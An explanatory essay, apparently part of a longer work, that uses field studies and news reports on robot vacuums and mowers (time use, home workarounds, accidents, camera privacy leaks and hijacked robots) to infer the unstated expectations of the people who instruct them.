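The Swiss participants joined mainly because they expected to spend less time vacuuming, and the Danish owners gave a similar reason for buying. Saving time seems like a clear objective, and Vrain and colleagues measured how much time the robot saved in Oxford.

| Floor cleaning per week, on average | Before the robot | Change during the 30-day trial | Change at the follow-up |
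|---|---|---|---|
| Number of times | 6 | +32% | −4% |
| Total duration, people and robot | 52 minutes | +189% | +44% |
| Time people spent cleaning | 52 minutes | −45% | −31% |

During the trial, people cleaned for about 28 minutes a week and the robot for about two hours. At the follow-up, people cleaned for roughly 36 minutes a week and the robot for about 40. People saved 24 minutes a week at first and about 16 later, but these figures exclude the time they spent preparing the floor, watching the robot and freeing it when it got stuck. One participant felt that "time has just shifted to different tasks".

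One couple in their thirties had cleaned their floors for only three minutes a week before the trial, so saving time cannot have been their aim. During the trial their floors were cleaned for 58 minutes a week, almost entirely by the robot. In one week, one of them spent more than two hours supervising it and staying nearby to untangle rugs from its rollers. They bought the same model afterward, and at the follow-up it still did three quarters of their floor cleaning. Most likely, they wanted cleaner floors but not enough to clean them themselves. The same explanation fits the Swiss man who had vacuumed once a month and then ran his robot daily.

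Other households spent the time they saved on more cleaning. One participant washed the skirting boards while the robot ran, and said the cleaner floors made the stairs look dirtier. Vrain and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Mizobuchi and Hiroaki in which people with robot vacuums shifted time to activities such as cleaning and cooking, and their households used more energy. Unlike the Oxford study, the trial used random assignment, which makes it more likely that the shift was caused by the robot rather than by the researchers' attention or the kind of people who volunteer.

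Saving time mattered to some people. The two Oxford participants who said they always felt rushed used the robot a great deal. But people seem to have wanted more than to save time. The schedule removes even the work of starting the robot, yet only one household in ten used it during the trial, for two runs a day. The others started the robot themselves, and most kept to the times when they had cleaned before. Their reasons included spontaneity and flexibility. One participant would put the robot in a room, press the button, shut the door and later carry it back to its base.

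Starting a robot by hand takes a few seconds and lets a person check for things a schedule leaves out, such as whether a child is asleep, someone is on the phone, or toys are covering the floor. The household never has to state these conditions, because someone considers them each time they decide whether to start the robot. A designer who automates the start to save people the trouble would have to find out what the conditions are.

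People changed how they used the robot after the trial, which makes it harder to say how much cleaning they wanted. By the follow-up, two of the households still using the robot had dropped the app and pressed the button on the machine instead. One participant ran the robot only "when needed". Floors were cleaned slightly less often than before the trial, but all but one household thought they were cleaned at least as often. A robot that had learned its schedule during the 30-day trial would have kept cleaning about a third more often than people had before they got it, long after most of them had stopped wanting that.

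## Reading workarounds as evidence of missing instructions

A workaround is a change people make to their home, habits or use of a robot so that the robot works acceptably. Somebody who can't say what they want from a robot vacuum may still move a chair for it every morning. A researcher can see them do this, but can't see why. The owner may want the floor under the chair cleaned, the chair legs left unscratched, or the robot to finish its run without getting stuck.

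### What people change

People have to repeat the smallest changes before every run. In Atlanta, Sung and colleagues found that people picked up clutter, folded area rugs and blocked the robot's path with toy cars. One man in the study by Fink and colleagues put his coffee table on the sofa before each run for the whole six months.

For *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, Zengin (2026) interviewed 16 people in Turkey who had used a robot vacuum for at least six months. The interviews took place online in 2021, so she saw none of the homes. Participants lifted kitchen chairs onto tables and moved armchairs out of the room. They also raised their curtains, because the robots treated a hanging curtain as a wall. One participant, whose living room had no door, piled cushions across the opening to keep the robot out. Another stood on a chair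 to put the robot on top of the wardrobe, trusting its sensors to keep it from driving off the edge.

Owners make other changes only once. People in Atlanta put a book under a lamp so that the robot would stop getting stuck on it, and cut the tassels off a rug. A Turkish owner folded the fringes under the carpets and glued them down. Another called a carpenter to change the legs of a bed, and a third raised a bed on stacks of wooden coasters. Among the Danish households that Schneiders and colleagues studied, one bought new legs to raise a sofa above "the magical 10cm threshold", and another made custom feet for its speakers so that the robot would not scratch them. At least five of the households removed thresholds between rooms. One of the Turkish owners broke out a bathroom threshold and learned only afterward that shops sell small ramps for getting over them.

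Some people adapt before anything goes wrong. One Danish household buys only furniture that suits the robot, and another designed its new house with a robot in mind. The couple that changed its apartment search after borrowing a robot leased a flat that the robot could get around.

*Facilitating Robots at Home* (Soma, Søyseth and colleagues, 2018) sorts this kind of work by when people do it. *Pre-facilitation* comes before the first run and includes placing the dock. *Peri-facilitation* is the continual work while the robot is in service, such as tidying up, freeing it and changing its brushes. *Post-facilitation* is a bigger change that people make, once they have learned what keeps going wrong, to reduce the continual work.

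The scheme explains why someone would take a hammer to a threshold after repeatedly carrying the robot over it. Its boundaries are less clear, as Soma and colleagues admit. They could not decide how to classify the book under the lamp, since people put it there after the robot arrived but could remove it in a second. To find out what a household wants, it is probably enough to note how often people make a change and whether they could undo it.

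### The work before and after the run

Before they owned robots, the Danish participants thought of vacuuming or mowing as a single job. With a robot, the job split into preparing the area, cleaning or mowing it, and maintaining the machine. The robot did only the second part.

The household's share of the work grows as the robot runs more often. Some Danish households had mopped about once a month and now had the robot mop several times a week, so they had to clear the floor and look after the machine more often. Most had known that the robot would need some setup, but some were surprised by how often they had to do the other work.

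*A Framework on Division of Work Tasks between Humans and Robots* (2020) reports on 13 people in Norway who tried robot vacuums at home for between a week and a month. One of them spent about two hours clearing the floor and putting chairs on the table before he could start the robot. He wrote in his diary that things end up on the floor because the shelves are full. An older participant, afraid the robot would get stuck out of reach under the bed, got a brother to fix the cables there.

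By the sixth month, people in Atlanta were folding rugs and putting wires away out of habit. Some kept the robot's cleaning brush next to their keys as a reminder to use it. In one Swiss family, the father emptied the dust bin every evening so that the mother could run the robot the next day.

The home studies rarely quantify this work, but Soma and colleagues do in one of their cases, a Norwegian hospital with 22 transport robots. The administration had expected the robots to need only occasional checks, but keeping them moving takes three full-time employees. The robots do the work of 15 to 25 people, so the hospital still saves a lot of labor. A household can't assume a similar ratio, because vacuuming takes so little time without a robot.

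The robot's designers automated the vacuuming and left the rest of the job to the household, including small tasks that nobody thinks to mention, such as moving a sock. For a robot with an arm, these leftover chores are a good first list of what the instruction "vacuum the ground floor" was supposed to include.

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that a robot could announce a planned run so that people have time to prepare. This would help a household that forgets to clear the floor, but the household would still have to clear it.

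### Gardens rebuilt for a mower

All 13 Danish households with a robot lawnmower altered their gardens, though some only slightly. Several sank a trampoline into the ground. Others removed flower beds, or put up fences to keep the mower from falling into a lake. One owner tiled a narrow passage where the mower kept getting stuck, so there was no grass left to cut there. Another household replaced the grass in front of the house and on one side with stones and tiles. This household had bought its mower to eliminate a chore, whereas it had bought its vacuum only to reduce one. If the robot couldn't reach all the grass, the household would have had to keep a manual mower too.

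The most detailed account of such changes comes from a single garden in Norway. Verne (2017), in *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming*, recorded what she and her husband did for their mower over three summers, from 2014 to 2016. The manufacturer recommended a plain, square lawn with few obstacles and no slope above 20%. Their garden was steeper in places and had more obstacles, but Verne bought a mower anyway after months of thought and some visits to neighbors who had one.

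The mower often stopped on its way up the slope to its base station, with an error message that the ground was too steep. A tree stump stood at the top, where the slope eased. Verne had planned to put flowerpots on it, but the couple had it ground out, removed the soil and wood chips, and sowed new grass. They also stopped using a sprinkler on the lawn while the mower was running, because the blades could cut the hose. They used their trampoline less and moved it often so that the mower could reach the grass underneath. When their daughter wanted to try out tents for a holiday, they switched the mower off until she finished.

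Fallen apples jammed the mower's blades, so in late summer Verne cleared the lawn before work, after work and, if she could, before going to bed. Whenever the mower stopped with an error, someone had to go out and enter a PIN, which took about two minutes. If it stopped while she was at work, the couple lost hours of mowing. They had expected installation to take work, but the daily chores took far more time than they had foreseen.

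One of the two mower owners whom Soma and colleagues interviewed also had a steep slope, an apple tree, a sandpit, and a stump that she had wanted to decorate with flowerpots. This is very likely the garden Verne describes, since Soma and colleagues thank Verne for her guidance, so the two accounts should count as one case. Only Soma and colleagues report that the owner had also thought about removing the apple tree, but held back because she partly regretted the stump. A workaround shows what someone was willing to do at the time, and they may later regret it.

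### Coding a workaround

To use such changes as evidence, a researcher needs to classify them consistently. The researcher should first record what changed, how often, which robot model the household had, and the reason people gave, in their own words. The researcher can then work through three questions.

1. *What outcome does the workaround protect or obtain?* The answer should leave out the workaround itself: "the floor under the sofa is clean", not "the sofa is higher". If there are two outcomes, each needs its own answers.
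2. *Could this robot have produced that outcome in this home if told to?* If not, the workaround shows a capability gap.
3. *Could the user have told it?* If the robot could have done it and had no suitable setting or command, there is a specification gap that nobody in the household could close. If a setting did exist, the researcher should find out whether the user knew about it and why they did without it. People may ignore a control because it is slow or unreliable, and then the interface needs fixing.

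The second question is about the robot the household owned. A coder used to current models may assume that a 2008 Roomba could have avoided the kitchen if asked, but it had no way to tell which room was the kitchen. "Unclear" is also an acceptable answer, and an honest coder will need it fairly often.

| Workaround | Source | Outcome | Could the robot have done it if told? | Could the user have told it? | Reading |
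|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sofa legs | Schneiders and colleagues | Clean floor under the sofa | No, it did not fit | Not relevant | Capability gap |
| Bathroom threshold broken out | Zengin | Clean bathroom without carrying the robot in | No | Not relevant | Capability gap |
| Tassels cut off a rug | Sung and colleagues | A run that doesn't end in a tangle | No, it had no map and could not avoid the fringe | Not relevant | Capability gap |
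| Apples picked up several times a day | Verne | Mowing without stoppages | No | Not relevant | Capability gap |
| Cushions across an open doorway, robot without a map | Zengin | Robot stays out of the living room | No, it could not tell rooms apart | Not relevant | Capability gap that a map would close |
| Barricade, robot with virtual walls | Zengin | Robot stays out of the living room | Yes | Yes, but the map often failed and took long to redo | Specification gap caused by a poor interface |
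| Bathroom door shut before each run | Schneiders and colleagues | Robot doesn't strand itself in the bathroom | Probably, by skipping the room | Unclear | Probably a specification gap; a capability gap if the owner wants the bathroom cleaned |
| Homemade feet for speakers | Schneiders and colleagues | Unscratched speakers | Probably, by keeping its distance | Unclear | Probably a specification gap |
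| No sprinkler on the lawn while the mower runs | Verne | Watered lawn and an intact hose | Yes, by staying at its base | Yes, by switching it off each time | Specification gap |
| Old magazines cleared from the living room | Fink and colleagues | Tidier room | Not relevant | Not relevant | The owner had already meant to do it |

These ten cases were chosen for their variety, so their proportions do not represent households in general. Still, when people alter something solid, such as a threshold or a sofa leg, the robot usually could not have done what they wanted. When people use barriers or change the timing, they are more likely to be substituting for an instruction.

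The cushions show why it matters to identify the outcome the family wants. Zengin includes several quotes about the living room from the participant who put them there. In one, the family rarely uses the room, so it doesn't need much vacuuming. In another, the robot keeps getting stuck on a coffee table with C-shaped legs, and the participant is pregnant and can't keep lifting it. In a third, the living room is where the robot gets the most use and works best. These accounts conflict, perhaps because the participant numbers got mixed up or the family's habits changed. If the room needs less cleaning, the family wants the robot to stay out, and a virtual wall would be enough. If the coffee table is the reason, the family may still want the room cleaned, and a virtual wall would only make it easier to leave the room uncleaned.

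A follow-up question can often settle this: "If the robot never got stuck, would you still put the cushions there?" A similar question would help with the speakers. A no-go zone would protect them but leave a dusty strip around them, and an owner who made custom feet for them may have wanted that strip cleaned too.

Even when a workaround makes up for something the robot can't do, it is evidence of what people want. Somebody who pays a carpenter to change the legs of a bed evidently cares about the floor underneath, though they may never have mentioned it. The amount they spend is a rough minimum for what the result is worth to them, as long as they knew the alternatives. The person who broke out the bathroom threshold might well have bought a ramp instead if they had known about that option.

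### When a workaround is not a complaint

One Danish owner finds looking after the robot vacuum far more satisfying than vacuuming. "It gives me satisfaction to clean the vacuum robot when it is completely clogged", the owner said, because afterward it visibly works again. All 24 households accepted the extra work, and those that had to carry the robot to another floor still preferred that to vacuuming. Schneiders and colleagues conclude that the kind of work a robot creates may matter more to people than the amount.

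Many of these owners came from robot enthusiasts' groups, so they probably enjoy maintenance more than most owners do. But a designer who assumes all upkeep is unwelcome will be wrong about at least some customers.

A robot can also be an excuse for a change that people wanted anyway. One family in the Swiss study bought covers for the television and game console cables. The cables had long annoyed the mother, especially when she vacuumed, but she did nothing about them until the family had the robot. The woman who cleared away her magazines had kept them in stacks for more than two years. She said she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them, and she was happy to have the space.

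Verne's account raises a harder problem, because her wishes changed along with her garden. She had wanted flower beds, variety and small surprises around the corners. After living with the mower, she no longer found a set of stone steps charming, because they kept the mower from reaching a patch of lawn below. She also became less inclined to protect a sapling growing in the mower's path. At times she felt "like I was working for Roberto", her name for the mower.

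A newer robot that tried to learn Verne's taste from her garden after those three summers would find a more open lawn with no stump. It might conclude that she prefers gardens that way, when she made those changes for the old mower. An indoor robot could make the same mistake if it learned a family's taste from a living room where the rugs have no fringes and the sofa stands on long legs. Photographs from before the first robot arrived would help, as would asking people which changes they would reverse if no robot needed them.

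### Households that won't adapt

Fink and colleagues found that households generally disliked adjusting their homes to the robot. Adjusting seemed easier for people who lived alone. In a shared home, everybody has to agree before a troublesome carpet can be removed, so one person's wish for a cleaner floor may never lead to a visible change.

Other people like their homes as they are. The Turkish participant with the cushions knew which furniture would work for the robot but did not want to choose the decor to suit it. Several Danish owners would not or could not alter their homes, including one who had sunk a trampoline into the garden for the mower.

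These households tend to restrict the robot instead. A Turkish owner with navy-blue kitchen carpets keeps the kitchen door shut because the robot turns in circles on dark surfaces. Another, whose radiators hang too low, runs the robot only when somebody is home to pull it out. A third never uses the remote start because the robot gets stuck under the bed. Some people give up altogether, as the man in Atlanta did when he found he had to clear the floor before each run.

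A researcher who looks only for altered furniture will therefore miss many of the people the robot serves worst. The researcher should also record closed doors, rooms the robot never cleans and features nobody uses, and ask the same three questions about them. The navy carpets show a capability gap as clearly as a raised sofa does, although the owner has spent nothing on them.

### What newer robots have made unnecessary

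TechRadar's *What's stopping robot vacuums from going mainstream?* draws on interviews with managers from five manufacturers and on its reviewer's experience. The most advanced models can raise themselves over tall thresholds, and some are slim enough to clean under low furniture. Buyers increasingly look for models that empty their own dust bins, refill their water tanks and wash their mops. Hair also tangles in the brushes much less often than it used to. The owner of such a robot may not need to remove a threshold or lengthen a sofa's legs. The Swiss father would only have to empty the dock now and then instead of doing his evening chore.

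These features are mostly limited to expensive models, and manufacturers have an interest in describing old problems as solved. The features also don't always work. A robot that misjudges a gap can still get wedged under the furniture, and one that fails to climb a step on its way back to the dock may not clean again that day. The reviewer has also watched robots ram a French door repeatedly.

A reliable map can replace a barricade. Some of Zengin's participants found that lifting the robot over a threshold onto the balcony disrupted its map, so they cleaned the balcony themselves. Maps have probably become more robust since those interviews in 2021, but a household that has had to redo its map twice may well go back to blocking the robot with cushions.

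People still seem to tidy up for robots that can recognize objects. The Roborock that Schneiders and colleagues lent out had a camera for object recognition, yet one of the couples that borrowed it still made sure no cables touched the floor. People in the Oxford trial also had to tidy up before runs. A manager at iRobot told TechRadar that customers still expect robots to get better at avoiding everyday obstacles without help. But even a robot that recognizes a sock and drives around it leaves the floor underneath dirty, so somebody still has to pick the sock up.

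Some households relied on limits that newer robots have overcome. The woman in the Swiss study who was glad that a door sill kept her Roomba in the kitchen never had to tell it to stay there. With a robot that climbs over sills, she would have to mark the kitchen on a map or start closing the door.

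## Reading accidents and the fear of them

People tell a robot what they want done. The things they want left alone are too many to list, so they rarely mention one unless they have seen it go wrong. Someone who would never have thought to say in an interview that a robot vacuum shouldn't break a mirror can explain, the day after it breaks one, exactly what it should have done.

*Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) reviews research on robot failures, including work that treats a breakdown as a chance to see assumptions people hold without noticing. But one accident can fit several assumptions. If a robot breaks a mirror, the owner may want it to keep away from mirrors, anything fragile, or anything that leans against a wall. A researcher can narrow this down by asking about similar cases, such as whether the owner would have minded the robot knocking over a laundry basket.

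### Mirrors, toys and a towel

In the first weeks of the Atlanta study, Roombas broke a full-sized mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Sung and colleagues found that people were fairly forgiving because they thought the robot was still learning about the home. But a Roomba without a map could not learn where the mirror stood. People learned from the accidents instead, and changed their homes to prevent more.

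People who have forgiven an accident may tell it as a funny story or leave it out, so what they did afterward is better evidence than how annoyed they sounded. Muravyov and Cila cite experiments in which people liked a robot more when it made deliberate mistakes, and others in which robots apologized, justified themselves or promised to improve. Such responses can help restore trust, but they might also make unstated expectations harder to find if people who accept an apology complain less.

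In Denmark, a robot lawnmower destroyed a towel left on the grass, then broke down and needed help. Schneiders and colleagues attribute this to the owner, who had not cleared the lawn. A person mowing by hand would have picked up the towel without thinking, so one could equally say that the instruction "mow the lawn" was incomplete. The choice between these explanations matters because it determines whether the owner's habits or the mower should change. In another household, someone started the vacuum remotely while cables and a bag lay under a desk, and the robot stopped with an error. That accident was harmless, but it had a similar cause, because the person who gave the instruction could not see the floor.

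### Pet waste

Suppose a dog has an accident on the floor overnight and the robot vacuum starts on schedule in the morning. A robot without a camera can't tell the mess from ordinary dirt, so it drives through and carries the mess along on its wheels and brushes. An early Roomba's crisscross path can spread it over a large area before anyone notices. The robot has followed its instruction to clean the floor, but its owner assumed that cleaning would not make the floor dirtier.

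The Jersey Evening Post described robot vacuums running into pet waste as a long-running problem for users. Older robots lacked the ability to avoid it. In 2021 iRobot announced the Roomba j7+, which has a front camera that views the floor and, as SlashGear reported, more processing power for recognizing objects. iRobot said the robot recognizes and avoids cords and pet waste, and under its "Pet Owner Official Promise" it offered to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste. Other manufacturers already claimed their robots could detect pet waste, but iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, said his company was the first to back the claim with a replacement, according to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*.

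The guarantee is much narrower than the expectation. Owners presumably don't want the robot to spread dirt of any kind, but iRobot's *What is P.O.O.P?* limits the guarantee to solid waste from cats and dogs, which excludes puddles, rabbit droppings and spilled yogurt. The guarantee lasts one year and covers only a replacement robot, not a ruined rug. The robot may still avoid messes that the guarantee doesn't cover.

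According to iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, the company later extended the promise to all its models with a front-facing camera. Owners of older robots got the new software free, but the promise didn't cover robots without that camera.

Once a robot recognizes the mess, somebody has to decide whether it should clean the rest of the room, stop, or alert the owner. The j7+ can start cleaning automatically when people leave home and stop when they return, so its camera has to check the floor as a person would have before starting the robot.

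### Pictures from test homes

Software that recognizes objects on the floor learns from examples, and the most realistic examples come from real homes. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that iRobot collected some of its pictures with development versions of the J7 series in 2020. Some of those pictures ended up on social media. The effort to meet users' unstated expectation that a robot will recognize what is on the floor thus led to a breach of their unstated expectation of privacy.

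Testers and employees ran the robots at home while the front cameras recorded. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label objects in pictures. Workers in Venezuela labeled one set and shared at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work. The shared images included pictures of a woman on the toilet and of a minor. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in December 2022, and nearly a dozen participants in iRobot's data collection then came forward.

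MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) compares what the testers signed with what they had assumed. A general agreement of about 1,300 words allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection" but did not mention that other people would look at them. A company spokesperson said that tests involving labeling had additional terms.

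iRobot also said that its agreement encouraged participants to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot ran. This is the same kind of preparation as picking up socks, but much harder, since children move around and a tester has to guess which moments will turn out to be sensitive.

The testers' assumptions varied with what they knew about AI. One thought the company would look at the video only to investigate a fault. Another, identified as B, expected people inside the company to label the pictures. Greg, an engineer at a software company, expected software to do about 80% of the work and people to look at the exceptions. Igor, who works in IT at a bank, knew that the videos would be labeled and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he objected to controls so loose that a contractor could export the data. All of them accepted the camera,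 so asking beforehand whether they minded one would not have revealed these differences.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the journalists asked about the images. iRobot said it had notified the people whose photos were in the leaked set, but did not answer when asked whether it would notify other participants. Ending the contract affected only one contractor, and people elsewhere could still label pictures from homes, a practice Angle defended as necessary for training the robots.

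Muravyov and Cila ask who gets to define a failure, and whether this incident counts as one depends on the answer. iRobot stressed that no customer data had been shared and that the participants had signed consent agreements, but the testers saw a breach of trust. Ecovacs, a Chinese manufacturer, collects such data from customers too, and uses photos, videos and voice recordings from their homes to train its AI, according to *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company says these customers are "willingly participating" in a product improvement program.

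### Strangers at the controls

In May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his Ecovacs Deebot X2 making a sound like a broken-up radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using the robot's camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. Swenson put the robot in the garage and never switched it on again. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes two similar cases within days, including one in Los Angeles where the robot chased a dog.

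The camera and remote control were supposed to require a four-digit PIN, but only the app checked it. The robot and the company's servers did not, so anyone who could bypass the app could also bypass the PIN. Two security researchers had warned Ecovacs about the flaw before presenting it publicly in December 2023. Ecovacs told Swenson that the intruder had probably used a password stolen from another website. It also said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but one of the researchers, Dennis Giese, told ABC News that the fix was insufficient.

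Swenson was glad the intruder had been so loud, because a quiet one could have watched his family without his knowing. An attacker could turn off the sound that warns people when someone is using the camera, so reports from owners probably miss the worst cases. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) describes how reporters silently photographed a consenting owner through his Ecovacs robot from outside the building. The owner, Sean Kelly, a father of three small children, had bought the X2 because he assumed that the flagship model would have the best security. Buyers can't easily check this. Consumer Reports found that none of the robot vacuum companies it tested earned high marks for data privacy, and that they gave vague information.

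A similar flaw came to light in early 2026, when Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He extracted the digital token that proved the robot was his, and DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, letting him see live pictures from their cameras (Lichtenberg, 2026). No customer would think to ask DJI to check which robot a token belongs to, but the servers apparently checked only that the token was genuine.

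When DJI announced a fix, thousands of vacuums were still exposed because the first patch had not reached all its servers. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI had also not fixed a flaw that let owners see their own camera's pictures without the PIN. In July, *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported a weakness in SharkNinja's cloud service that could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

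Households expect that no stranger can look through their robot, whatever its brand, but each company patches only its own flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) advises people to keep apps and robot software up to date and to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network, which gives the household another chore.

### Accidents that people prevent

People start checking for possible accidents during the robot's first run. Parents in Atlanta put their own feet under the Roomba to see whether it was safe. All 16 households with pets ran it with the animals in the room to see how the animals reacted, and someone with chemically treated concrete floors looked for scratches from the brush. Fink and colleagues saw some of the Swiss participants put the robot on a table to see whether it would drive over the edge. By recording these tests, a researcher can list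 feared accidents that the household may never mention in an interview.

The Danish parent who never ran the vacuum while away from home was still cautious after owning it for a year and a half. "I start to doubt if I have removed clutter from the floor", the parent said, and preferred not to take chances. Three other Danish households, all new to home robots, also avoided starting theirs remotely, but Schneiders and colleagues attributed this to too little trust in the robot's ability.

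Newcomers may relax after a few uneventful runs, but the parent would still need to know what was on the floor. A robot could send a picture of the room before it starts, which might reassure the parent but would hardly suit the Swiss participants who felt that an unwatched robot intruded on their privacy.

The Swiss woman who feared for her Persian carpets kept the robot in the kitchen, and Fink and colleagues report no damage to the carpets. Her fear may have been unfounded, but she still wanted the carpets unmarked. In an incident log from her home, carpets would appear to be no problem.

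Such caution also distorts accident rates. Suppose that the four or so bathroom sessions in the Swiss diaries all went well. Even if the robot had a 50% chance of an accident on each bathroom run, it would complete four runs without one about 6% of the time. People had probably also chosen times when the floor was dry. A low accident count is informative only alongside the number of runs under the same conditions and a list of the conditions people avoid. To learn why people avoid them, a researcher can ask, "What would have to change before you left it running while you were out?"

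### A form for recording incidents

Sung and colleagues mention the broken mirror without explaining how it happened, so nobody can tell whether the robot hit it directly or pulled on a wire. A short form filled in soon after each incident would preserve such details. It should record the instruction in force, what the robot did, what expectation was breached, who noticed, the repair, and how much it covers. The instruction includes schedules, settings, and any rules the engineers built in.

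| Instruction | Action | Expectation breached | Who noticed | Repair | What the repair covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn (Schneiders and colleagues) | Mower destroyed a towel and broke down | It leaves belongings alone | Owner | Someone got the mower working again | Only that breakdown |
| Clean the floor (iRobot) | Vacuum spread pet waste | Cleaning doesn't make the floor dirtier | Owner, on finding the mess | Camera, object recognition and a guarantee | Solid cat and dog waste, on models with a front camera |
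| Clean and record images (MIT Technology Review) | Robot recorded private moments; contractors shared them | Pictures don't leave the company's control | Journalists, about two years later | iRobot ended one contract and notified the people in the leaked images | One contractor |
| Allow remote control with an account and PIN (ABC News) | Robot let a stranger watch, steer and shout | Only the household can use the robot | Owner, because the intruder was loud | Ecovacs blocked the intruder's internet address and changed the PIN check | One intruder; Giese disputes the rest |
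| Obey the owner's token (Lichtenberg) | Servers gave one owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums | Only the household can use the robot | Another owner, by chance | DJI patched its servers, at first incompletely | This flaw, but not the PIN flaw |
| Clean the kitchen only (Fink and colleagues) | None outside the kitchen | Carpets stay unmarked | Nobody; the owner feared it | Owner kept the robot off the carpets | All robot damage to the carpets, which the robot no longer cleans |

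The last column is the easiest to leave out. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the access to cameras and microphones and DJI's fix. Someone who read only that summary would probably think the matter was closed.

Whether a repair fully covers an expectation depends on how broadly the researcher words the expectation. The j7+ does well against "don't spread dog mess" but less well against "don't spread dirt". Writing down the expectation before learning about the repair helps, as does checking the wording with the owner. The researcher can then check whether the repaired robot would also avoid two similar accidents, such as a puddle of cat vomit and an overturned flowerpot.

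## Finding out whose expectations count

The person with the app gives a robot vacuum its instructions, but everyone in the home lives with the result. Schneiders and colleagues report that in 17 of 20 Danish households with more than one person, the same member always ran the robot and the others had very little to do with it. (Their participant list shows 19 homes with two adults, or 21 counting single parents, so it is unclear how they reached 20, but a home or two would hardly change the result.) The exceptions were probably the three homes where both partners considered themselves users. Two of those had only borrowed a robot for ten days, and the researchers had deliberately introduced it to everyone there.

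In two other homes, the partner at home sometimes called or texted the partner who was out to ask them to start the robot. Both had the app, and the one at home could also have pressed the button. The app's log would presumably show these runs as remote starts by the partner who was out. A robot that learned from the log might infer that this partner likes it to clean while they are away, when the request came from the partner at home.

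Schneiders and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geeng and Roesner that found a similar division in smart homes. One household member typically looked after the technology because the others lacked the interest or skill. People who don't want to learn an app may still have strong feelings about what the robot does.

### Does a robot spread the work?

Two American studies found that a robot vacuum can change who cleans the home. According to NSF, Forlizzi saw more men and younger people cleaning, often in pairs, once a family had a Roomba, while the stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. One 13-year-old gradually took over the robot and moved it into her bedroom, which she cleaned every week without being nagged. In Atlanta, Sung and colleagues also found that men and children took on more of the cleaning. In three of the 15 homes with children, children aged nine to twelve became the main users.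 They taught themselves from the manual, emptied the bin and changed the filters.

The Swiss households changed little. At first, children gathered crumbs and put them in the robot's path, but they soon stopped. Men did 14% of the ordinary vacuuming and ran 23% of the robot sessions, so women remained the main users. One mother told Fink and colleagues that "since my husband never vacuums it's only me using it".

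The model of robot might explain some of the disagreement. A child can press the button on an early Roomba, whereas the Danish owners mostly used apps, and an app makes it easy for one person to take charge. But the Swiss households also had Roombas with buttons. The date doesn't explain much either, since the Swiss study began only about three years after the Atlanta study ended.

Novelty is a more plausible explanation. The Atlanta children's early enthusiasm had faded by two months, and one of the three households where children ran the robot had apparently stopped using it by the last visit. Still, Sung and colleagues saw little change in who the main user was between two and six months, and Forlizzi followed her families for a year. But only three of her six families had a Roomba, so one enthusiastic teenager makes a large difference to the result.

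The families in Peru and South Korea had the same robot model for the same six months, yet the cleaning spread to more people only in Peru. Neither the robot nor the length of the study can explain the difference. The way each family already divided its housework seems a likelier explanation, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as spreading the work. Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners for *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008), and almost as many men (132) as women (139) called themselves the main user. Of those men, 89 lived with someone else, and only 27 of the 89 had been responsible for vacuuming before. The other 62 had apparently taken over the job, which looks more like a swap than sharing. The researchers recruited mostly through the classified-ads site Craigslist and surveyed only one person per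 robot, whose partner might have described the arrangement differently.

A swap would also fit the Danish results, since one person ran the robot in most homes and most of the people interviewed were men. It creates a problem for whoever writes the objective, because the person who used to vacuum knows where the dirt collects and how clean the floor has to be, but somebody else now instructs the robot.

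### What different people notice

The Swiss men rated the robot's intelligence at an average of 4.5 out of 7, and the women rated it at 3.4. The men pointed out that it could detect stairs and obstacles and recharge itself. The women were more concerned with the dirt it missed ("it can't be smart!" one said). Men also rated it more useful (5.2 against 4.4). With so few usable ratings, neither difference was statistically significant.

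Fink and colleagues attribute the gap in usefulness to women being the main users. If they are right, the gap has more to do with who has to clean up what the robot leaves behind than with gender. A designer who interviewed only the men would hear about sensors and might conclude that the robot cleaned well enough.

Age mattered in other ways. Two participants, aged 62 and 71, avoided their ordinary vacuum cleaners because of the weight and liked the robot because it was light. Older participants also had trouble assembling the charging station. Teenagers could presumably have helped, but they tried the robot once and lost interest.

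*People's Perception of Domestic Service Robots: Same Household, Same Opinion?* (2011), an earlier paper on nine households that had lived with a Roomba for two weeks, suggests that members of a household tend to share an opinion of the robot. Some of that agreement may be politeness if people rated the robot in front of one another, as they did in the six-month Swiss study. A couple can also agree that the robot is quite good and still argue about when it should run.

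### People who never instruct the robot

Sung and colleagues use the term "non-users" for those, including guests and pets, who don't regularly run the robot but still interact with it. Young children often belong to this group. In the Swiss homes, children built walls from furniture and other objects to keep the robot out of places where they didn't want it. They had no account or settings, so a wall was the closest they could get to a no-go zone. A parent who cleared the wall away before the next run would also remove the limit the child had set.

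Parents often speak for children in research too. For *Robots in Family Routines* (2024), Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues asked 150 American parents how helpful a small talking robot could be in 48 family and child routines. The parents gave one of the highest ratings, 3.45 out of 5, to keeping to time limits on children's fun, such as video games and playing outside. The researchers did not survey the children, who might well have rated it lower.

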